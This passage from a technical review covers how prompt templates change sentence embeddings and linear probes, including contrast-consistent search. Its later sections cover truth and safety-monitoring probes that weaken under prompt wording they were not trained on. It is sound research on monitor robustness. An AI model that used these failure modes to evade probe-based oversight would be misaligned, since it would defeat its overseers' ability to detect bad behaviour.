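Zhang and colleagues then kept PromptEOL and put fixed text in front of it. One prefix, Pretended CoT, is *After thinking step by step,* but the model still reads the prompt only once and does no step-by-step thinking. The other, Knowledge Enhancement, is a sentence saying that subjects and actions matter more than descriptive details. On LLaMA 2, the average rose from 70.03 to 76.86 with Pretended CoT and 77.14 with Knowledge Enhancement.

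Much of this gain came from a different layer. They took the PromptEOL features from the last layer and the features for the two longer prompts from the one before it. Their own comparison of layers separates the two effects. (The paper labels these scores as averages over seven datasets, but they match its results for STS-B.)

| Template on LLaMA 2 | Last layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
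| PromptEOL | 71.66 | 76.30 |
| Pretended CoT | 72.73 | 78.95 |
| Knowledge Enhancement | 77.15 | 80.34 |

Pretended CoT on the second-to-last layer beats PromptEOL on the last layer by 7.3 points, but changing the layer alone accounts for 4.6 of those points. When Lin and colleagues took all features for a given model from the same layer, the advantage of Pretended CoT on Mistral fell from the original 1.8 points to 0.2. They also found that the last layer performed worse than earlier ones on all three models they examined, which they attribute to its closeness to next-token prediction.

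These prompts produce very similar features. Lin and colleagues compared them on LLaMA 2 using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same texts, with 1 being a perfect match. Each pair among PromptEOL and the two longer prompts scored above 0.9. PromptEOL also shared 76% of its ten most likely next words with Pretended CoT and 69% with Knowledge Enhancement. Evidently, modest changes in how the vectors are arranged can move an STS score by two points.

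The template matters less when the features are read from the text instead of the end of the prompt. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, grouped single words into categories such as furniture and birds, using eight templates on eight models, most of them autoregressive. Of the four read-outs they tried, the average over the word's own tokens varied least across templates. All eight templates continue after the word, if only with a full stop, but in an autoregressive model the text after the word can't affect the features of the word's own tokens. In Lin and colleagues' tests of whole sentences on LLaMA 2, PromptEOL and Pretended CoT differed by only 0.9 points with the mean over tokens, but both scored at least 23 points lower than with the last token.

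### Larger and newer models

The OPT results, which cover a 500-fold range of model sizes, don't show that larger models depend less on exact wording.

| OPT parameters | *means* | PromptEOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.32 | 67.00 | 3.68 |
| 350M | 62.33 | 65.03 | 2.70 |
| 1.3B | 68.46 | 73.18 | 4.72 |
| 2.7B | 68.38 | 69.30 | 0.92 |
| 6.7B | 67.66 | 72.10 | 4.44 |
| 13B | 65.61 | 71.86 | 6.25 |
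| 30B | 64.01 | 72.43 | 8.42 |
| 66B | 64.49 | 68.84 | 4.35 |

The gap is smallest at 2.7 billion parameters and largest at 30 billion. The scores stop improving at 1.3 billion. Gaps of a point or two are weak evidence here, because Jiang and colleagues also found that storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 changed PromptEOL's scores by −2.2 to +2.6 points.

The choice between Zhang and colleagues' two prefixes mattered less in larger OPT models. Pretended CoT led by 2.0, 2.7 and 8.9 points at the three smallest sizes, from 350 million to 2.7 billion parameters, but the two prefixes were within 0.3 points of each other at 6.7 and 13 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other, longer prefix needs a model with better comprehension. But in Lin and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 scored 4.5 points higher with the longer prefix despite having only two billion parameters, so size can't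 be the only factor.

Lin and colleagues also provide the best comparison across model generations, having run six one-word prompts on four models. The prompts are PromptEOL, the two prefixes, a prompt that repeats the sentence, and two short rewordings.

| Model | Release | Lowest | Highest | Range | Range without the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2023 | 68.68 | 77.23 | 8.55 | 3.71 |
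| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 59.60 | 75.43 | 15.83 | 2.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2024 | 64.86 | 73.94 | 9.08 | 8.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 69.45 | 75.35 | 5.90 | 2.84 |

The worst prompt on all four models was *The representative word for sentence: "X" is:"*. It calls for a single word and ends in a colon and an open quotation mark, which are all the features a prompt should have according to the reasoning behind PromptEOL, yet it scored 15 points below PromptEOL on Mistral. Mistral has the widest range of scores of the four models with this prompt included and the narrowest without it, so the table doesn't establish which model is the most sensitive. The best prompt was different for every model.

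Lin and colleagues' own method runs the text through the model a second time with its words in reverse order and averages the two vectors. This narrowed the range somewhat on all four models, for example from 15.8 to 10.2 on Mistral.

No comparable test with several templates seems to exist for models released in 2025 and 2026. Lin and colleagues included one 2025 model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only with Pretended CoT. It scored 67.43, the lowest of ten models and almost 10 points below LLaMA 2 7B with the same prompt. One prompt can't show whether Qwen3 gives poor features in general or just needs different wording. Among the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the 3-billion model did best.

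*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures sensitivity in models' answers instead of their features. It finds that sensitivity decreases with size within a model family, and that almost all instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than their base versions on ARC, a set of science questions. These results may not carry over to features, because an answer stays the same as long as the right option remains the most likely, whereas an STS score responds to small changes in every vector.

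Instruction tuning improved the features in Yamada and Zhang's tests. With the best template for each model, it raised the test score from 21.7 to 37.1 for Llama 3 8B and from 11.3 to 35.1 for the 70B version. But the instruction-tuned 8B model's scores ranged from 18.0 to 37.3 across twelve templates. Without the base model's scores on the same templates, we can't tell whether tuning made the features more or less sensitive.

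## What changes when a classifier is trained on the features

Under direct inference, the wording of a template can move a frozen model's STS score by tens of points. When a probe is trained on the features instead, changing the prompt often moves its score by a point or less, partly for geometric reasons.

### Shifting every vector by the same amount

Suppose that a change of template adds the same vector b to the features of every text, so that r becomes r + b. A linear probe for two classes computes w · r + c and chooses a class by the sign of the result. Here w holds the learned weights and c is the intercept, a learned constant. On the shifted features, keep w and replace c with c′ = c − w · b:

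w · (r + b) + c′ = w · r + w · b + c − w · b = w · r + c

Every text gets the same score as before, and therefore the same class. Training reaches this solution automatically. The training loss depends only on the scores, and the usual L2 penalty, λ|w|², applies to the weights but normally not to the intercept. Every probe on the old features therefore has a counterpart on the new ones with the same loss and penalty, so the best probe before the shift corresponds to the best probe after it.

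Cosine similarity has no intercept to adjust. The example below adds (0, 2) to all four vectors in two pairs.

| Pair | Original vectors | Cosine | Shifted vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 0) and (0.2, 0) | 1.00 | (2, 2) and (0.2, 2) | 0.77 |
| Q | (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | (0, 3) and (0.6, 2.8) | 0.98 |

P has the higher cosine similarity before the shift and the lower one after it. If people had rated P as more similar, the shift would turn a perfect ranking into a reversed one. The points keep their positions relative to each other, so the distance stays at 1.8 within P and 0.63 within Q. Cosine changes because it depends on the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, and the shift moves the points relative to the origin.

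Raising a probe's threshold is enough to handle the same change. For example, a probe that selects texts whose two coordinates add up to more than 1.5 picks out only (2, 0). After the shift, a threshold of 3.5 picks out the same text, now at (2, 2).

Subtracting the dataset's mean vector before taking cosines gives direct inference the same protection, because the shift also moves the mean by b. Whitening includes this step, which may partly explain why it improved BERT's features so much without a template.

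### How much of a real change is a shift?

A real template does more than add a constant, because attention mixes its tokens with the text differently for each text. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how much of the change between prompts a constant shift can explain. They gave a model the same texts under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and took the hidden state at the last token. They then looked for a single map from the first set of vectors to the second.

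They began with a constant shift and allowed more freedom at each step: rotation with uniform scaling, separate scaling of each axis, any affine map (a linear map plus a shift), and finally a small neural network. They fitted each map on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest. They used the language models OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, and ran similar tests on three models that also take images.

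On average, the constant shift explained the largest share of the change for every type of prompt pair. But a shift leaves the distances between texts unchanged, so it can't explain why texts that shared an attribute formed tighter clusters in the top layers when the prompt asked about that attribute. The affine map was the first to reproduce most of this new arrangement.

A linear probe can compensate for many affine changes too. If r becomes Mr + b, where M is an invertible matrix, the weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and the intercept c − w′ · b give every text its old score, but the L2 penalty can now change. If the template shrinks a useful direction to a tenth of its length, the probe's weight in that direction must be ten times as large, which makes the penalty on it a hundred times as large. The training loss usually outweighs the penalty when there are many labelled examples, so the probe still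 recovers the direction. It may not when there are few, so how much the template matters should depend on the number of labels.

Most of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's prompt pairs ask different questions, whereas the templates in earlier sections mostly reword one request. They tested rewordings once, with three paraphrases of the emotion question on Llama 3. Except in the earliest layers, maps fitted to a paraphrase predicted the features under the original wording almost as well as maps fitted to the original wording. Rewordings of a question therefore seem to move the features to roughly the same place. But they measured errors relative to the large change from the topic question to the emotion question, so a difference that looks small in this test could still reorder many cosines.

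### Twenty-six templates on three small models

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy directly tested how prompts affect probes. They expected a prompt relevant to the task to improve the features for that task, and an irrelevant prompt to have no effect or make them worse.

Their 26 templates include five for each of four tasks: detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, identifying a topic, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Five more consist of random words, and the last is the text alone. One toxicity template is *Check for toxicity: X*, and one random template is *Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?: X*. They applied the templates to eight datasets and trained logistic-regression probes on features from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They tested differences for statistical significance with the bootstrap, which resamples the test examples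 many times and checks how often a difference persists.

The scores below use the mean over tokens in the last layer. They are F1 scores on the toxic class for Wiki Toxic, a set of Wikipedia comments, and accuracies for IMDB film reviews and AG News.

| Dataset and model | No prompt | Random words | Toxicity | Sentiment | Topic | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Toxic, BERT | 60.65 | 61.11 | 61.55 | 61.57 | 61.09 | 0.92 |
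| Wiki Toxic, RoBERTa | 61.17 | 61.87 | 61.68 | 61.24 | 61.50 | 0.70 |
| Wiki Toxic, GPT-2 | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 | 59.84 | 0.97 |
| IMDB, BERT | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.05 | 87.28 | 86.95 | 0.38 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.17 | 90.48 | 90.53 | 0.56 |
| AG News, BERT | 90.37 | 90.36 | 90.46 | 90.43 | 90.38 | 0.10 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 91.37 | 91.40 | 91.42 | 91.37 | 91.37 | 0.05 |

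No range in the table reaches a full point, even though the prompts run from sensible instructions to nonsense. Relevant prompts don't reliably help more. Toxicity prompts improved BERT's detection of toxic comments by 0.90 points, and sentiment prompts by 0.92. On the same dataset, random words worked best for RoBERTa, and every kind of prompt lowered GPT-2's score. On Swahili news, BERT's F1 score from the second-to-last layer rose from 67.59 without a prompt to 68.64 with random English words, a larger gain than from any of the three kinds of instruction.

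Many of these differences are statistically significant, but that is because the test sets are large (64,000 comments for Wiki Toxic and 25,000 reviews for IMDB). The table also gives one score for each group of five templates, so it doesn't show how much the templates within a group differ.

The results for natural language inference are harder to use. On RTE, one of the two datasets for this task, BERT's last-layer accuracy ranged from 47.84 to 51.26, a wider range than in any row above. But RTE has only 277 test examples, so the standard error is about 3 points, and its two classes are nearly balanced, so guessing gives about 50%. The probes had learned almost nothing, so we can't use their scores to judge whether prompts matter.

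In Stankevičius and Lukoševičius's tests, a template raised the average STS score of BERT's last-layer mean by about 8 points under direct inference. With a probe, the same read-out gained less than a point from any group of prompts on the three datasets in the table. This comparison is rough because the tasks and templates differ. A cleaner comparison would score the same templates on the same texts, with and without a probe.

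Reading the features from a single token doesn't always make a probe more sensitive. With BERT's last-layer CLS token, the range across the five groups grew from 0.92 to 1.58 on Wiki Toxic and from 0.10 to 0.62 on AG News, but it shrank from 0.38 to 0.19 on IMDB.

### Where the remaining effect comes from

A control experiment on Wiki Toxic separates the effect of attention from the effect of adding a vector. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy ran the text and the template through BERT separately, then averaged the text's vector r and the template's vector t to get the features (r + t)/2. Because t is the same for every text, this halves each r and shifts it by a constant.

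The last-layer probe scores then ranged only from 60.47 to 60.49, as expected from the translation argument. (In the second-to-last layer, two differences of 0.02 points were statistically significant, because a test set this large makes even tiny differences significant.) The differences of up to a point in the main experiment must therefore arise inside the network, where the template's tokens influence the text's tokens.

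Another variant supports this. The model read the whole prompt, but the average covered only CLS and the text's own tokens. For BERT's last layer, toxicity prompts still raised the Wiki Toxic score by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 when the average included the template. More than half of the gain came from changes to the text's own hidden states.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also computed task alignment, a score that needs no probe. It measures how well the classes match clusters of the features, from coarse clusters to fine ones. Task alignment correlates with probe scores at 0.75. They take this as a sign that prompts change how the classes are distributed among the features, but the correlation appears to pool all the datasets, so it may mostly reflect that some tasks are easier than others. On Wiki Toxic, the bare text has the highest alignment and the lowest probe score for both BERT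 and RoBERTa. A prompt can evidently make the classes cluster slightly less well and still make them slightly easier for a probe to separate.

These findings all come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy point out that these models were pretrained on far less text than current ones, and that the findings may not carry over to large instruction-tuned models.

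### Prompt format in the hidden states

The features of a larger model clearly reflect the prompt's format. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied prompts that differ only in details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. For each of 31 tasks, they ran 1,000 examples through LLaMA 2 7B in ten formats and took the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt. They reduced each vector of 4,096 numbers to its coordinates along 100 principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and trained a classifier based on decision trees to identify the format. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task, compared with 10% for guessing.

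Being able to identify the format from the features doesn't mean that the format damages them. Shifting the features by a large enough constant for each format would also make every format identifiable, but a probe trained separately for each format would lose no accuracy.

Sclar and colleagues did find that tasks whose prompt formats are easier to tell apart in the model's features tend to have less stable answers. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. For each task, they measured the performance spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. They also trained a classifier to identify the format from only the top two principal components of the features. The classifier's accuracy correlated with the spread at 0.424 when the prompts contained one worked example and at 0.555 when they contained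 five. These correlations account for 18% and 31% of the variation in spread, leaving most of it unexplained.

The trace that format leaves in the features becomes a problem for a probe when format and label are correlated. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They took the examples of each type from a different benchmark, and the probe reached 100% accuracy. They then removed from the features everything a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes.

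Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format. The drop to chance can't establish this, because each benchmark supplied exactly one label, so removing the differences between benchmarks also removes the differences between labels, whatever the model represents. The original 100% accuracy doesn't show that the model represents types of reasoning either, since the probe could have reached it by recognizing the benchmark. Anyone who compares templates with a probe should therefore put every class into the same template.

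### Good features behind wrong answers

When a prompt causes a large model to give wrong answers, its features may still be good. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, examined this in Llama 3.1 8B with a measure of how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes. The measure, manifold capacity, is

α = P / D*

where P is the number of classes. To find D*, one projects the features at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, until a plane can no longer reliably separate one class from the rest. D* is roughly the number of dimensions at which this happens. A high capacity means that the classes remain separable in few dimensions.

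The main task was to label sentences with one of five emotions. When the prompt contained five worked examples, the model's accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, depending on the examples. Accuracy could fall below the 0.2 expected from guessing because any output other than a label counted as wrong. Capacity at the last token barely changed. Even the least accurate runs had a higher capacity than a prompt with an instruction and no examples, although that prompt gave good accuracy.

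Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the model's output layer failed to use well-organized features, and suggest that a linear classifier trained on those features could overcome the problem. That seems likely, but they did not train one. Capacity measures how separable a given set of texts is, which is not quite the same as how accurate a classifier would be on new texts.

The relevance of the prompt did matter in experiments by Kirsanov and colleagues. They labelled every sentence for emotion, topic and intent, and measured how well the features separated one set of labels when the worked examples in the prompt were about another. In the last layers, adding more of these off-task examples made the classes harder to separate at the last token. This differs from what Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy found, but they also used a different read-out. When Kirsanov and colleagues averaged over the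 sentence's own tokens instead, a plain instruction had little effect in the early and middle layers, which is closer to the results for the small models.

Probes on other recent models also show some dependence on the prompt. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts, which give little or no description of the task, with instruction prompts, which state the task and the possible labels. They used ten prompts of each kind and models from the Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of the models' answers varied by 20 to 30% on average across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3% across the instruction prompts.

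Pecher and colleagues argue that the models can do the task internally under either kind of prompt and go wrong when producing the answer. Their probe results only partly support this, because the correct labels were also harder to decode from the hidden states under minimal prompts. Training a probe therefore doesn't remove all of the prompt's effect, since some of it is in the features. For sentiment and news topics, however, the minimal prompts give neither an instruction nor a list of labels, so they are arguably not reasonable prompts for the task.

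### When the template still matters

Prompt sensitivity is largest when nothing is trained and the features come from a single token. This was the case in the tests that took features from BERT's final punctuation mark and in the tests of three templates on models with about seven billion parameters.

It is small when a new probe is trained for each template with enough labels, at least in small models. A few thousand labels seem to be enough. The smallest training set on which the probes clearly beat guessing had about 3,000 news articles, and BERT's accuracy there ranged from 88.85 to 89.50 across the five groups of prompts. With only a few dozen labels, the L2 penalty could make the template matter more, but these experiments don't test that. The last-token features of large models are also less certain, because the results on separability and decoding suggest that a prompt which leaves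 out the task, or points to a different one, can make them worse. (Fine-tuning changes the features themselves, and left differences of only a few tenths of a point between the templates that Zhang and Li compared.)

The probe also has to be retrained when the template changes, since its intercept cancels only the shift that was present during training. In the example with pairs P and Q, the old threshold of 1.5 would select all four of the shifted points instead of one. Real probes can fail in a similar way. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained without a prompt to detect true statements did not work consistently once a prompt asked the model whether the statement was correct.

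## Probes for truth and for monitoring under changed prompts

Retraining a probe for each new template is easy on a benchmark, where labels are available, but harder in AI safety. Researchers there use probes to tell whether a model treats a statement as true, or to flag bad behaviour while the model is running. In tests reported in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after bad behaviour began than a monitor based on another language model, Kimi K3. People who use a monitored model write their own prompts, so a monitor has to work with wording its builders never saw.

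### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a truth probe without labels. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts with opposite answers, such as x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is true. CCS runs the model on both texts and takes the hidden state φ at the last token of each.

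The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is that one text ends in *Yes* and the other in *No*. CCS removes much of this difference by subtracting the average of each group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean over all the *Yes* texts and μ⁻ is the mean over all the *No* texts. Burns and colleagues subtract these means separately for each prompt, which also removes any constant shift that a template adds, much as a refitted probe would.

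The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses θ and b to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answers 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence loss is 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of only 0.01. The losses don't determine which side is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the probe's answers and kept the more accurate.

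They tested six models on ten datasets, with 8 to 13 prompts per dataset. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are masked models that they had fine-tuned on natural language inference, and GPT-J is autoregressive. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 combine a bidirectional encoder with an autoregressive decoder. The averages below exclude T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation over prompts |
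|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Model's answers, balanced between the two options | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

The figures support the abstract's claim that CCS halves prompt sensitivity. But Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all of a dataset's prompts, so the test contained no unfamiliar wording. The labelled probe varied even less, which suggests that the stability comes from the normalized features and the mixture of prompts at least as much as from the two losses. They also trained on a single prompt and tested on all of them. CCS often worked well there with little data, but they reported only the average accuracy, not the spread.

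They also put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was less robust when it used hidden states from the decoder instead of the encoder, falling from 81.0% to 73.5%. The prefix may not have misled the model as intended, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect on its answers.

### How a distracting feature can win

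The central objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) is that the losses don't single out truth. Let h(q) be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it contains an even number of words. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) answers every question with h(q), yet both its losses are zero, because its probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero.

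This proves only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the prompt could make CCS find the wrong feature. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, an autoregressive model with 70 billion parameters. To the end of each prompt they added either *Banana* or *Shed* at random. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment dropped from a high level to the 50% expected from guessing. In many of the 50 training runs, CCS instead separated *Banana* from *Shed* perfectly.

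This result requires the hidden state to encode a combination of the label and the added word. CCS chooses "positive" when p(x⁺) > p(x⁻), which means when θ · φ̃(x⁺) > θ · φ̃(x⁻). Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so anything that *Banana* adds equally to both sides cancels. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for "positive" with *Shed* and for "negative" with *Banana*, and −1 for the other two combinations. Each word follows half of the reviews, so this coordinate averages zero over both the "positive" texts and the "negative" ones, and subtracting μ⁺ and μ⁻ does not change it.

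Sentiment is likewise a coordinate in the probe's input, and its value depends on whether the label matches the review. The losses don't favor either coordinate. But if the coordinate for the added word varies more, a smaller θ is enough to produce confident probabilities, and training will tend to reach that solution first. The prompt can therefore determine what an unsupervised probe detects.

More natural prompts had similar effects. When the prompt described Alice as an expert and stated her opinion of each film, which was chosen at random, CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the instruction-tuned model FLAN-T5, the result was equally clear only when Alice was more emphatic. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might not represent Alice's beliefs at all, since it would give the same answers if it only checked whether the two mentions of "positive"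 or "negative" matched.

In another prompt, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then matched her answers on new texts about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods were less affected, one that classifies by the first principal component of φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and one that groups these differences into two clusters.

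The final prompt test, which added no distractor, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. Attributing the instruction to a professor made little difference. The effect was less systematic in the other models.

### Replies and repairs

One argument for CCS is that its probes transfer between tasks. A probe that Burns and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across their datasets, which would be surprising if it had learned a quirk of those reviews. The TruthfulQA result could also be interpreted differently. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS requires a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and an instruction to avoid myths may encourage this. If so, the instruction is a relevant part of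 the prompt.

Burns has also argued that only a few features will behave like truth, so one could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what many groups and characters believe helps a model predict internet text. Neither side has counted these features, but the Alice experiments show that at least one other such feature can be more prominent than the intended one.

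The dispute is mainly about training without labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the altered prompts had not erased the relevant information. They also found that CCS agreed with the principal-component method more often than their accuracies alone would predict. In the original study, the principal-component method averaged 70.1%, only a point below CCS, so CCS's two losses appear to contribute little.

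Researchers have since developed methods to make the distractor less prominent. The research group EleutherAI found that CCS varied greatly across runs, datasets and models, and developed a successor, VINC-S, that favours directions whose scores stay the same across paraphrases. This should reduce the effect of incidental wording, but it might not exclude Alice's opinion, since every paraphrase could preserve it.

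*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that the original normalization removes only the most salient difference, and that the next most salient may not be knowledge. It therefore groups the hidden states into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. In the *Banana* example, the troublesome coordinate is constant among the "positive" texts of the *Banana* cluster, so subtracting that cluster's mean removes it. Sentiment remains because the cluster contains reviews of both sentiments. If the clusters were split by sentiment instead, the same step would remove the feature that the probe is supposed to find.

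Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the sycophancy, punctuation or tense of solutions to mathematics problems, independently of whether the solutions were correct. The most salient of these features caused large drops in performance. On political statements and online comments, most methods detected political leaning or toxicity even when the prompt clearly specified something else. A combination of principal components avoided this problem for political statements but not for comments, and no method was reliable throughout.

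### Refitting a probe or keeping it fixed

There are two ways to test whether a probe depends on the prompt. Researchers can train a new probe for each prompt and compare the scores to see whether the information is available under every prompt. They can also train a probe under one prompt and apply it unchanged under another, as happens when a monitor is in use, to see whether the same probe can still read the information.

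Most of the results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding the same vector to every example's features changes all of a fixed linear probe's scores by the same amount, so it can't lower the probe's AUROC.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the probes trained with and without the question had almost perpendicular directions. When probes trained on bare statements were tested on statements with the question, those for simple facts lost accuracy sharply in some layers, and those for statements that require counting lost a lot of accuracy across the layers. Probes for arithmetic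 were more robust. The bare statements end in a full stop and the prompted ones in a colon, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the relevant layers.

The difference in direction alone would be weak evidence. If two coordinates both equal +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and both perfect. The drops in accuracy show that the fixed probes failed. Missing information alone can't explain these drops, at least for simple facts, because a probe trained in a later layer on one-step arithmetic under the instructions classified these facts almost perfectly under the same instructions.

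Adding an instruction to judge a statement mattered much more than how the instruction was worded. Probes trained under different wordings were closely aligned with each other.

### Monitors under a shorter prompt

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran a fixed-probe test on six instruction-tuned models with three to eight billion parameters. They used six datasets, made up of two-option and four-option versions of multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU. Just before the model answered, a probe predicted which option was correct.

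All probes were trained under a standard prompt, which includes an instruction to respond with only the letter of the chosen option, and none were retrained for the two variants. The minimal variant leaves out this instruction and keeps the question, the options and the final "Answer:". The verbose variant gives the instruction at greater length.

Their standard probe reads one layer of the model directly. An anchored probe instead receives the angles between the hidden state and the hidden states of 300 reference questions, from either one layer or all layers. Because every model can process the same reference questions, an anchored probe from one model also works on another. For this transfer, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that did best on the other available models, without using labels from the target model. The table gives the size of the average change under the minimal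 prompt, in points out of 100.

| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, same model | 11.1 | 23.7 |
| Anchored, same model, all layers | 8.1 | about 14 |
| Anchored, same model, one layer | 8.9 | about 14 |
| Anchored, from another model, all layers | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Anchored, from another model, one layer | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Under the minimal prompt, same-model probes do worse in every case. The standard probe's average AUROC falls from about 93 to 82, below that of the all-layer probe transferred from a different model, which stays near 90.

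Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that same-model probes exploit features that work only for one model and one style of prompt, and that these features are of no use after transfer. Selection could also explain the difference, because each transferred probe had already worked well on several models, while the same-model probes had not been screened this way. The comparison doesn't include transferred probes without this selection, so it can't separate the two explanations.

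In a related task, probes that predicted which option the model would choose, right or wrong, mostly stayed within a few points under the minimal prompt. The model's choice evidently remained readable in the same place, and the loss was specific to predicting the correct answer. Without refitting the probes for the minimal prompt, we can't tell whether the information about the correct answer moved or became weaker. Bakker and Louizos's averages are all for the minimal prompt, so they don't show how much the longer wording mattered.

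### Rewording the statement itself

Other recent studies change the text that the probe judges instead of the instructions around it, with conflicting results. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that truth probes get worse when the text's presentation changes superficially, across several probing methods, model families and datasets. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that changing the register (the style of language) leaves the truth direction in medical questions largely intact, but that negation and a change of dataset cause failures.

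*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the largest drop. In models fine-tuned on wrong answers, an honesty direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. The change in wording may not be the cause. The paraphrases came from a separate set of 106 questions, so the direction may have failed because the questions were new. Replacing a few words also lowered the AUROC as much as restructuring the sentence or translating it into another language and back, but if wording were the cause, larger changes should lower it more.

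A monitor can become unreliable under a new prompt even if its AUROC stays the same. The recall figures from Bakker and Louizos don't rule this out either, because they assume a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives under the new prompt. In practice, a monitor's builders set the threshold in advance, so a prompt that raises every score could cause many false alarms without changing the AUROC or the recall figures.

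## How prompts are searched for, and how selection inflates scores

Researchers who test frozen features can choose their own prompts, whereas a monitored model's prompts come from its users. Researchers usually choose by prompt search, which means trying several prompts and keeping the one that scores best on labelled data. The search budget is the number of prompts they try and the number of labelled examples they use to choose among them. It determines how much work the search takes and how much of the best prompt's lead over the others could be luck.

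### Templates written by hand or by a model

Jiang and colleagues found the template *This sentence: "X" means MASK.* through a manual greedy search. Testing each template took 3,000 runs of BERT, one for each sentence in the 1,500 development pairs, so the eight templates in their table took 24,000 runs. The table lists only some of the results, so the full search took more, but they don't give the total.

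They also generated templates with T5, a language model that fills gaps in text. In the existing method, T5 is given texts and their label words, and writes the wording that connects them. Sentences have no label words, so Jiang and colleagues used dictionary definitions as the texts and the defined words as the labels. For example, *orange* was the label for "a large round juicy citrus fruit with a tough bright reddish-yellow rind".

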